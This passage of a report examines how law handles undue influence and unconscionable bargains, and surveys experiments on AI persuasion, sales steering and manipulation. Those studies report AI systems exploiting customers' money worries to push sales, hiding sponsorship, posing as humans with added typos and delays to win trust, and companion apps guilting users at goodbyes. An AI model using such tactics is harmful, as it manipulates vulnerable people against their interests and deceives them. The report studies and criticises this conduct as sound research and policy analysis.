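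A customer who insists on paying a fraudster may also be risking other people's money. Under the British rule, banks refund most eligible victims, so the bank may bear the loss, and the payment can finance frauds against others. These are good reasons to let a bank hold a suspicious payment even when the customer objects, but they don't justify freezing everything the customer owns.

An independent appeal would address some of the concern about mistakes. In Singapore, the head of the police decides appeals against orders made by police officers. A judge or tribunal would be another guardian, with less reason to defend the original decision.

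## How does the law protect the weaker party to a bargain?

Courts usually get involved only after someone has signed or paid, and must then decide whether the bargain stands. Fraud and duress are the best-known grounds for cancelling one. A civil fraud claim generally needs a deliberate lie that the customer relied on, and duress needs illegitimate pressure, traditionally an unlawful threat. That leaves a gap, because a salesman who neither lies to a widow nor threatens her can still sit in her kitchen until she signs.

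Two other doctrines partly fill the gap. Undue influence lets a court set aside a transaction that someone obtained by improper pressure or abuse of trust. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a bargain that unfairly exploits a weaker party.

| Ground | What the weaker party has to show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual undue influence | The other party's pressure or control took away their free choice | The court cancels the transaction, and each side returns what it received |
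| Presumed undue influence | They trusted or depended on the other party, and the transaction needs explaining | The same, unless the other party shows that the choice was free |
| Unconscionability (United States) | They had no meaningful choice, and the terms were unreasonably one-sided | The court refuses to enforce the contract or the unfair part of it |
| Unconscionable conduct (Australia) | They were at a special disadvantage, and the other party took unfair advantage of it | The court cancels the transaction, sometimes with conditions |

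The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the leading English decision, explains that "presumed" undue influence is a rule about evidence. Suppose a patient gives her doctor a house. The law assumes that doctors have influence over their patients, just as it assumes solicitors have influence over their clients and parents over their children. In most other relationships, including marriage, the giver would have to prove that she trusted or depended on the recipient. A house, unlike a Christmas present, is a large enough gift to need explaining, so the court will infer that the doctor abused his influence unless he produces evidence that he didn't. The rule helps people who can't say how the other party persuaded them.

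American lawyers divide unconscionability into two parts. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties made the bargain, for example whether the seller hid a term in small print. Substantive unconscionability concerns the terms themselves, such as a wildly excessive price. Courts usually look for both, and many accept less of one if there is a lot of the other.

### A resignation after 40 hours without sleep

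The California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) shows how a claim of undue influence can survive when claims of fraud and duress fail. In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a primary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime in California. By his account, he had just been released on bail and had not slept for 40 hours when the district's superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat. They said they were trying to help him and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. If he resigned at once, they would keep the matter quiet. Otherwise, they would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed a resignation, and although the charges were dropped the next month, the district refused to take him back.

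Odorizzi's duress claim failed because the district had a right, and even a duty, to start dismissal proceedings, so its threat to do so was lawful. His fraud claim failed because he hadn't alleged that his visitors knew they were saying anything false. The court also refused to presume a relationship of trust, since an employer and employee negotiating a departure each look after their own interests. But it held that he had a case for undue influence, which it described as excessive pressure on someone vulnerable to it. A temporary weakness such as exhaustion could count as vulnerability.

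The court listed seven signs of "overpersuasion" and said that pressure may be excessive when several are present together. Odorizzi's account fits all seven, and high-pressure sellers can produce most of them in one visit.

| Sign | Odorizzi's account | High-pressure selling |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Just after his release on bail | A visit soon after a bereavement |
| Unusual place | His flat | The customer's living room |
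| Demand to finish at once | He had to resign immediately | The seller won't leave without a signature |
| Heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay | Dismissal and publicity | The price goes up tomorrow |
| Several persuaders | The superintendent and the principal | The seller rings a "manager" for help |
| No adviser on the weaker side | He was alone | The seller calls when the family is out |
| Claim that there is no time for advice | No time to consult a lawyer | Asking a relative would mean losing the discount |

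These signs are useful to customers as well as judges, because people can recognise them without knowing what the seller is thinking or whether the pitch is true.

However, a hard sale isn't necessarily invalid. The court said that a woman who buys an unfashionable dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles has to keep it. Its examples of undue influence are more extreme. In one, within days of a man's funeral, four of his relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign away her share of his estate. In another, a land broker and four companions woke a woman at one in the morning to sign a commission agreement. The court decided only that Odorizzi could pursue his claim, since nobody had yet tested his account.

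The list also suits sudden pressure better than slow influence. Someone who courts a victim for months, working alone and without hurrying them, shows few of the signs. If the courtship is a lie, the victim can usually claim fraud. A person who slowly comes to depend on a truthful but self-interested adviser would do better to rely on the presumption based on trust.

### Can independent advice free someone from influence?

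*Etridge* dealt with eight cases in which wives had used their share of the family home to guarantee their husbands' business debts. The wives said their husbands had pressured or misled them, but the banks were the ones trying to take the houses. The judges ruled that a bank has to take precautions whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and the relationship between them isn't commercial. If it doesn't, it may be unable to enforce the guarantee because of what the husband did. It can normally protect itself by getting written confirmation that a solicitor has explained the risks to the wife.

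The solicitor has to meet the wife without her husband. At a minimum, the solicitor should explain the documents, tell her how much she might owe and that she could lose her home, make clear that the choice is hers alone, and check that she wants to go ahead. The same solicitor can also act for the husband if there is no conflict of interest, because hiring a second one would cost more.

The wives' lawyers argued that such advice was a charade and that the banks knew it. The judges found some of the advice disturbingly poor, which is partly why they set a minimum standard for it. But they refused to make solicitors certify that a wife was acting freely, because the necessary questioning would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. They also accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone's influence. Their procedure therefore does more to help a wife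 who doesn't understand the transaction than one who is being pressured into it.

In 2025 the UK Supreme Court extended this protection to some joint loans. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the couple in Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank took out a £384,000 remortgage, about a tenth of which paid off the man's own debts. The court ruled that a lender has to take precautions if more than a trivial part of a joint loan benefits only one borrower.

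### A stereo on instalments

*Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned the terms of a sale. Williams had bought household goods on instalments since 1957, and in 1962 the store sold her a stereo for $514.95. Under the contract, the store spread each payment over everything she still owed money on. If a customer owed $10 on a bed and $300 on a television, a $31 payment would take only $1 off the bed, so the store could repossess the bed until she had paid for the television too. When Williams fell behind, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957.

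The store knew she could hardly afford the stereo. The back of the contract listed the name of her social worker and her monthly government payment of $218, on which she supported herself and seven children. A lower court had condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help her. The appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether this contract was unconscionable.

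The dissenting judge thought Williams had understood her position exactly. He also pointed out that poor people may need credit, and that some stores take big risks in lending to them and set their prices accordingly. If courts strike down the terms that protect those stores, some customers may get no credit. This is a serious objection to banning such terms outright, but it is a weaker objection to cancelling a particular sale that the store knew the customer couldn't afford.

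### Special disadvantage in Australia

Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, examine how Australia's High Court has developed its law on unconscionable conduct since Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio (1983). In that case, an elderly migrant couple with limited English had mortgaged property to guarantee the overdraft of their son's company. They thought they were risking no more than $50,000, and the bank knew the company was in trouble. The court cancelled the guarantee because the couple were at a "special disadvantage", meaning they couldn't properly judge their own interests, and the bank knew or ought to have known it.

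The High Court of Australia was much less generous to the weaker party in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013). Harry Kakavas, a diagnosed pathological gambler, lost $20.5 million at Crown's casino in 14 months. Crown had offered him rebates on his losses and flights on its corporate jet. He argued that it had exploited his inability to make sensible decisions at the table. The judges answered that he had repeatedly decided, while away from the table, to return, and that lawful gambling in the ordinary course of business isn't victimisation. They also required the casino to have actually known of his disadvantage or deliberately ignored it, so carelessness wasn't enough. A casino presumably has a good idea of what brings big gamblers back, but the court let Crown profit from such knowledge.

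The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) concerned a 36-year-old woman from eastern Europe who had moved to Australia to marry a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. Ten days before the wedding, when her family had already flown in, she learned what was in the prenuptial agreement he wanted. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and only $50,000 if they separated later without children. He told her there would be no wedding unless she signed. Her solicitor urged her not to, and she understood the solicitor to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. She signed it, and signed a nearly identical one after the wedding.

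All seven judges in *Thorne v Kennedy* found unconscionable conduct, and five of them also found undue influence. Australian Contract Law's page of extracts from the case includes the trial judge's remark that "Every bargaining chip and every power was in Mr Kennedy's hands." Ms Thorne understood good advice but ignored it, which counted in her favour because it suggested that she wasn't choosing freely. If the woman who kept paying "Donnie" while half knowing that he didn't exist could have found someone to sue, the same reasoning might have helped her.

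### How much does the stronger party have to know?

| Case | Stronger party | What it had to know |
|---|---|---|
| *Odorizzi* | School district | No separate test, but visible distress makes it easier to show unfair advantage |
| *Etridge* | Bank | That someone was guaranteeing another person's debts for non-commercial reasons |
| *Williams* | Store | No separate test, but its knowledge of her income was part of the circumstances |
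| *Amadio* | Bank | It knew or ought to have known of the disadvantage and its effect |
| *Kakavas* | Casino | It actually knew of the disadvantage or deliberately ignored it |
| *Thorne* | Future husband | For unconscionable conduct, generally that he knew or ought to have known; he did know |

The Australian tests conflict over how much the stronger party has to know, and Bigwood and colleagues quote a New South Wales court that saw an "evident tension" in the cases. They think the High Court has narrowed the doctrine too far by looking for predatory conduct. They would extend it to "transactional neglect", their term for carelessly failing to protect someone whose disadvantage was sufficiently known.

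Requiring actual knowledge can also reward a business for not finding out. In Stubbings v Jams 2 (2022), the lenders' solicitor avoided learning about the finances of a borrower with no income and relied on certificates stating that the borrower had received independent advice. The High Court treated the certificates as window dressing and refused to let the lenders enforce the loans.

### Vague, late and seldom used

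Critics have complained for decades that nobody can tell in advance what these doctrines forbid. The American law professor Arthur Leff argued this about unconscionability in 1967, and an English judge observed in 1887 that no court had ever tried to define undue influence. Defenders usually reply that a precise definition would show exploiters how to evade the law. Courts can also provide certainty where businesses need it most, as the House of Lords did when it told banks which steps to take.

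A more damaging criticism is that the remedy comes after the loss. Ms Thorne began her case in April 2012 and won in the High Court in November 2017, after her former husband had died. These doctrines, like cooling-off periods, are little use against a fraudster who has vanished. They work better against banks, shops and relatives. The prospect of losing in court can also change what such parties do beforehand. Banks, for example, send guarantors to solicitors because they want the guarantee to hold.

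Few victims sue. A lawyer may cost more than they lost, and someone who is still under another person's influence is unlikely to want one. Relatives can sometimes act later. In one Australian case, a man who couldn't read gave his only land to a relative of his wife, and the administrator of his estate recovered it after his death. Australian consumer law lets a regulator take a business to court for unconscionable conduct and seek penalties, without relying on each victim to come forward. Action by a regulator seems the better remedy when many people each lose a small amount.

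### Who is responsible for an AI system's influence?

Suppose a widower has talked to a companion app every night for a year, and it persuades him to buy a lifetime membership for £20,000. It doesn't lie to him or threaten him. He later wants his money back.

Recent American lawsuits over chatbots have mostly sought compensation for an injury, whereas the widower wants to undo a bargain. Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum (2026), in *When AI causes harm*, describe plaintiffs who sue under the law of negligence and defective products, alleging that chatbots made mental health crises worse.

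He can't sue the app, because an AI system isn't a legal person. The obvious defendant is the company that sold him the membership through it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is less clear who should be liable if one company trains the model, a second runs the app and a third sells the product the app recommends. A court could borrow from *Etridge* and require the seller to take precautions when it knows that its customers come through an app they are likely to trust.

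The widower would also have to prove that he trusted the app, since AI companions aren't among the relationships in which courts assume influence. A year of nightly conversations would be good evidence. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) note that courts have generally applied undue influence between humans and that AI isn't sentient. That may not matter much, because the main question is whether he chose freely, and a person can depend on something that has no feelings. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, the family-law scholar Clare Huntington calls AI companionship "a new kind of relationship" and stresses that people experience it as real.

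If the app used the same influence to sell a million lonely people memberships at £10 a month, the presumption of undue influence would help none of them, because a membership at that price doesn't need explaining the way a £20,000 one does.

Some scholars would impose duties on the company from the start. A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first, as a solicitor must for a client. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues for holding conversational AI to a similar standard. The widower would then have a much easier case, because a fiduciary can't normally use a client's trust to sell him something for its own profit. But legislators and courts may be reluctant. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks says that an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users' information shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. Marks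 thinks the fiduciary approach was sound and that the proposal failed because of the nature of the platforms.

The hardest question is whose knowledge counts. The app's user model may record that the widower is grieving, though no employee has read it. The company could argue under the test in *Kakavas* that nobody knew, and the widower could answer under the test in *Amadio* that a company ought to know what its system has recorded. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's top court looked at what the programmer had known. That made sense for software that followed fixed rules, but the programmers of a companion app can't foresee what it will infer about each user.

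Marks also describes a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by objective standards. A court would ask whether the app had treated the widower as a reasonable adviser would, without looking for a guilty mind. This standard wouldn't reward companies for not reading their own records. But if courts counted everything in those records as the company's knowledge, companies might stop recording signs of distress that could help an app protect its users.

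### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Legislators have begun to write specific rules instead of waiting for courts to adapt old ones. American state legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it bans certain kinds of influence by any AI system, including two that relate to unfair bargains.

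One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The other covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and so distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

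Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to harm anyone. This largely avoids the problem of whose knowledge counts. Regulators can also act before anyone has lost money.

The Act's wording still leaves room for argument. Grief and loneliness aren't on its list of vulnerabilities, though a regulator might treat them as part of a "specific social situation". A loss of £20,000 might be significant harm, but a loss of £10 a month probably isn't significant for any one person. The ban on manipulation also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might be able to add up small losses. The preamble says that ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation, so regulators will face the same difficulty as the judges who had to separate overpersuasion from a saleswoman's wiles.

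Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but not these bans. People can complain to a regulator under the Act, but it doesn't itself cancel a contract or entitle them to compensation, so a customer in the widower's position would need another law to get his money back.

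## How well do AI systems persuade and exploit what they know about a user?

Experiments show that AI systems can win people's trust and change their decisions, which a companion app would need to do to talk a widower into an expensive membership. The systems can also infer a good deal about people from what they write. But in single conversations, having a file on the person has made them only slightly more persuasive. So far, skill at arguing, patience and constant attention seem to matter more.

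### Inferring traits from a chat

A user model can begin with an ordinary request for help. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes instructions for having a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, list everything it can infer about a user, with a reason and a confidence score for each item. Scores of 0.9 or more are for things the user stated clearly, and scores below 0.3 are for speculative guesses. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to explain a pension letter that his late wife would have dealt with. The list might begin like this:

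| Inference | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| He is a widower | He mentions his late wife | 0.95 |
| He is retired or close to it | The letter is about his pension | 0.8 |
| He isn't used to handling money | His wife dealt with such letters | 0.6 |
| He lives alone | He mentions nobody else | 0.3 |

The Alliance for Mature Americans had to send a salesman to the house to fill in a "smoke sheet" with facts like these. The model estimates its own confidence, however, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean it is right 80% of the time.

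In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had GPT-4 infer facts such as age, income and home city from people's Reddit comments. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers had supplied the correct answers, so the test covered only facts that a careful person could also work out. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even fairly simple programs can infer some sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

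Leaving out names and addresses gives limited protection. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that remove such details tend to miss indirect clues, such as a landmark that only one city has. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that these clues also add up over repeated conversations.

The evidence that chatbots can infer personality is weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that earlier tests relied largely on artificial text or on labels from crowd workers. Asymmetric modeling also requires predicting what someone will do, and knowing their age or personality is only a step towards that.

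### Changing minds in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and on average the AI models moved them by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

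The researchers then measured how much different changes added to the effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict which would persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
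| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Someone in a nine-minute chat can't check 25 claims, and may be impressed by how many there are.

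A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in their views. But the researchers paid people to take part, and few would otherwise spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot.

Telling a model to manipulate people doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of them read cards with one-sided information about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. The rest discussed one of these subjects with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of pushing them one way. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told Gemini to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

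In the policy discussions, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained such a tactic with those instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet Gemini often changed about as many minds without the instructions as with them. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because they put people off, or because Gemini used them when someone was already resisting.

The subject mattered more. Gemini was most effective, compared with the cards, on investments. There it also made people more likely to stake a real bonus of about a dollar. It was least effective on supplements, and the cards did better on one measure.

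### Does information about the person help?

The best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and three colleagues, in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information, and that its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. Both figures express the same result, because 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81.

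This is compatible with the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, only about a twentieth of the average effect, because the two studies made different comparisons. The 81.2% compares an AI that had the information with people who didn't, so it combines the value of the information with any difference in skill. Jiang, Li and colleagues note in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human debaters without the information. That suggests the information helped, but a sample of 900 people is too small to measure how much. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with and without the information, in a sample more than 80 times as large.

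The two experiments also used different information. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 had demographic details about its opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's initial opinions and reasons and, in some versions, details such as age and party. No version added more than one point to the persuasive effect.

A model given no file on a person still gets information about them from the conversation. If someone says "my rent has doubled", the model can use that whether or not it was given the person's age and income. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measure how much a file adds to a conversation, not how useful it is to know the person. Adapting to such remarks may explain part of conversation's large advantage over a written message, though a conversation also has room for more arguments.

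A file on the user might help more with a written message than in a conversation, because the reader can't answer. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than general ones. *LLM-Generated Ads* reviews other research that found only modest gains over a well-written general message. Both results could be true if only some profiles lead to a much better argument. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tailored AI messages to individuals, so there is still little evidence.

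### AI sales assistants

AI models can also steer what people choose to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who read e-books used either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". The chatbot ran on one of three American models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2).

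| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

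When the researchers told the chatbot to sell, it steered about 34 more shoppers in every 100 towards a sponsored book. Without that instruction, chatting made little difference. The warning and labels reduced the steering by too little to distinguish from chance. The five models performed about equally well.

The chatbots nearly always promoted sponsored books with superlatives. Shoppers' choice of a sponsored book was more closely associated with the chatbot describing the other books flatly or attaching caveats to them, which a seller can do without knowing anything about the customer. Tailoring the pitch to the shopper was also associated with sponsored choices, but less strongly.

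After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But about two-thirds of participants took the dollar, so most can't have cared much which book they got. Someone choosing a pension would probably be harder to steer.

Jiang and colleagues describe another experiment, by Sabour and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave people advice while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. If 20% of people would have chosen it anyway, that increase would raise the share to between 56% and 67%.

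### Using a customer's weakness

Jiang and colleagues tested whether AI customer-service assistants would use a customer's troubles to make a sale. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they found which of two options a model recommended when it had no sales goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

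Some of this could come from selling harder to everyone, so the researchers paired each message with its opposite, such as one from a customer who said money was no issue. Suppose a sales goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's situation as leverage from 2% to 22% for poor customers, and from 2% to 12% for comfortable ones. Being poor then adds 10 percentage points to the increase.

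| Models | Replies that pushed the sales goal | Extra effect of money worries |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open models | 54% | 10.4 points |
| Three Gemini models | 87% to 91% | Between 7.5 and 21.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67% | Between 7.5 and 21.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31% | −6.7 points |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2% or less | No significant increase |

Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money worries. They offered anxious customers relief and told poor ones that the purchase was really a saving. Customers who knew little about the subject were not at extra risk. The open models were more likely to use a customer's claimed knowledge as a reason to buy.

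The open models exploited weaknesses more when the instructions offered reward points for a sale and told them to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The extra effect of money worries rose to 15.8 points. The researchers added the reward and the advice together, so the rise may show that theory of mind helps a seller, or the reward alone may have caused it.

The customers were invented and each exchange had only one reply, so the tests show what the assistants would write but not whether it would work on real people. The customer also stated the weakness in a sentence, so the assistants didn't have to discover it. GPT-5.4-mini even advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it had been told to sell. Its results and those of GPT-6.1-sol suggest that developers can train models not to exploit customers this way.

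Models can also learn such behaviour without a sales goal. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Williams and colleagues in which models trained to get favourable feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation.

Companies that make companion apps have a reason to keep people talking, and some of their apps use emotional appeals to do it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), an AI model posed as a user, exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The study collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps and identified six manipulative tactics, including implying that the companion would be hurt if the user left. The companions had only a few messages from each simulated user, so such appeals don't require a detailed user model.

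### Building trust over a week

Gaining someone's trust usually takes longer than one conversation. Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders at scam compounds and also had 22 people message two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising.

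The researchers had to make the agent less machine-like. It split long replies into several messages, added small typing errors, waited a few minutes before answering and went offline at night. If a participant stopped replying without saying goodbye, it might send a friendly message to restart the conversation. Its user model was just the last 20 messages and a summary of each previous day.

At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human asked.

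In a group of 22, those percentages come to about ten people and four people. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human, so some participants may simply have preferred one app. Another ten people dropped out before the end. The conversations were platonic and used only text, and nobody lost any money, so the 46% is weak evidence of how many people would send their savings to a fraudster.

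The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training and wrote to participants as part of their job. An experienced fraudster might have done better, so the study shows only that an AI can outdo a briefly trained person over a week.

Participants sent most of their messages to the AI and described it as a good listener. One called talking to it "almost addictive". The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, but people accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. Detailed knowledge of the participants therefore can't have been the main reason they trusted it.

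When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also fits Levine's theory that people seldom look for deception until something prompts them to. The participants may have had enough evidence all week but no reason to ask whether they were writing to a machine. Commercial safety filters also failed to recognise romance-baiting conversations as fraud.

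### What developers test

Google tests some of its models for manipulation before releasing them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, along with cyberattacks, AI research, and biological and other weapons. Akbulut and colleagues give details of the tests behind that report. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory warning level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. An AI shopping assistant that steers people towards one book instead of another would fall far below that level.

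xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation. An unofficial summary, InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, describes an Anthropic test in which models ran influence campaigns with simulated social-media tools. That would measure a model's ability to help manipulate the public, which isn't the same as winning over one user.

Outside researchers have tested whether models will attempt harmful persuasion, which is separate from how well they persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. A model that refuses such requests may still be highly persuasive on an ordinary subject.

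None of these results is much evidence of how well a model exploits what it knows about a user. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques, companionship and romance to future research.

Companies have also replaced most of the models in these experiments, and nobody appears to have repeated the political, shopping or week-long experiments with the latest ones. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026. Newer models aren't necessarily more persuasive. In the political experiments, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger, and it beat an earlier version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. A model's size seems to matter less than how the company trains it after its initial training.

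### How much comes from knowing the person?

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems persuade mostly through general abilities. To produce many relevant claims quickly, a system has to know the subject, and to criticize the other books, it has to know what else is for sale. In the week-long study, patience and constant attention are the most likely explanations for the agent's results. The agent came across as a good listener and tried to restart conversations that had lapsed. Its human rivals were chatting as part of their job, so they had time to do the same, but they may have found it harder to stay interested for a week.

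Knowing something about a person helps a model choose an approach. The sales assistants used different arguments on anxious customers and poor ones, and they needed only one sentence from the customer to do so. If that is typical, a model may get much of the benefit from a few facts that people mention in conversation, and a detailed file may add little more.

That might not hold for an assistant that someone has used for years. It could have a record of which arguments had worked on them, when they tended to give in and whom they usually asked for advice, none of which appears in demographic data. *Tailored to you* (2026) studies the effects of personalisation over time, comparing assistants that draw on past chats with ones that draw on a survey. To measure how much memory adds to persuasion, researchers could have people use the same assistant for six months, erase its memory for a random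 half of them, and then have it make the same request of everyone.

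## How does an AI persuader differ from a con artist?

A con artist chooses the target, does the talking and keeps the money. When an AI does the talking, someone else may profit from the conversation, or no one may have planned the manipulation. Which of these is happening partly determines whether people are safer than they would be with a con artist.

Criminals can use AI to run frauds. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and fake-police scams and to forge passports and legal notices, until OpenAI disrupted it.

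A company can also use its assistant to support its sales. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which chat with users who click on an advertisement in ChatGPT. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that these chats are labeled and that OpenAI describes them as separate from ChatGPT's own answers.

Manipulation can also be an accident of training, as when a chatbot trained on users' ratings learns to flatter them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study how misbehaviour can emerge similarly when models compete for audiences. Some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) called flattery a by-product of training, while others called it a business decision to keep people talking. Both could be right, since a company that notices that accidental flattery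 is profitable and leaves it in has made a decision.

### When a failed conversation costs two cents

AI can make conversation cheap. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten AI models posed as a seller who gives away garden furniture but wants the delivery fee in advance, and the same models played the buyers. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each.

Herley's targeting model shows what this could do to fraud. In the earlier example, one person in 1,000 was viable and each victim brought in $2,000. How selective the fraudster had to be depended on this value:

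(1 − d)/d × C/G

At $20 per failure it was 9.99. At two cents it is 999 × 0.00001 = 0.00999, a thousand times lower. With the same ranking as before, the results for a million people are roughly as follows:

| | $20 per failure | $0.02 per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying that makes someone worth pursuing | 1 in 101 | 1 in 100,001 |
| Viable targets pursued at the best cut-off | 358 of 1,000 | Nearly all 1,000 |
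| Others pursued at the best cut-off | 14,760 | 948,000 |
| Profit at the best cut-off | $421,000 | $1,980,500 |
| Profit from pursuing everybody | −$18 million | $1,980,000 |

Nearly everyone becomes worth pursuing, including the 642 viable people whom the human fraudster left alone. The ranking also loses almost all its value, since it now adds only about $450 to the profit. A sucker list might still help a fraudster pick the right story for each person.

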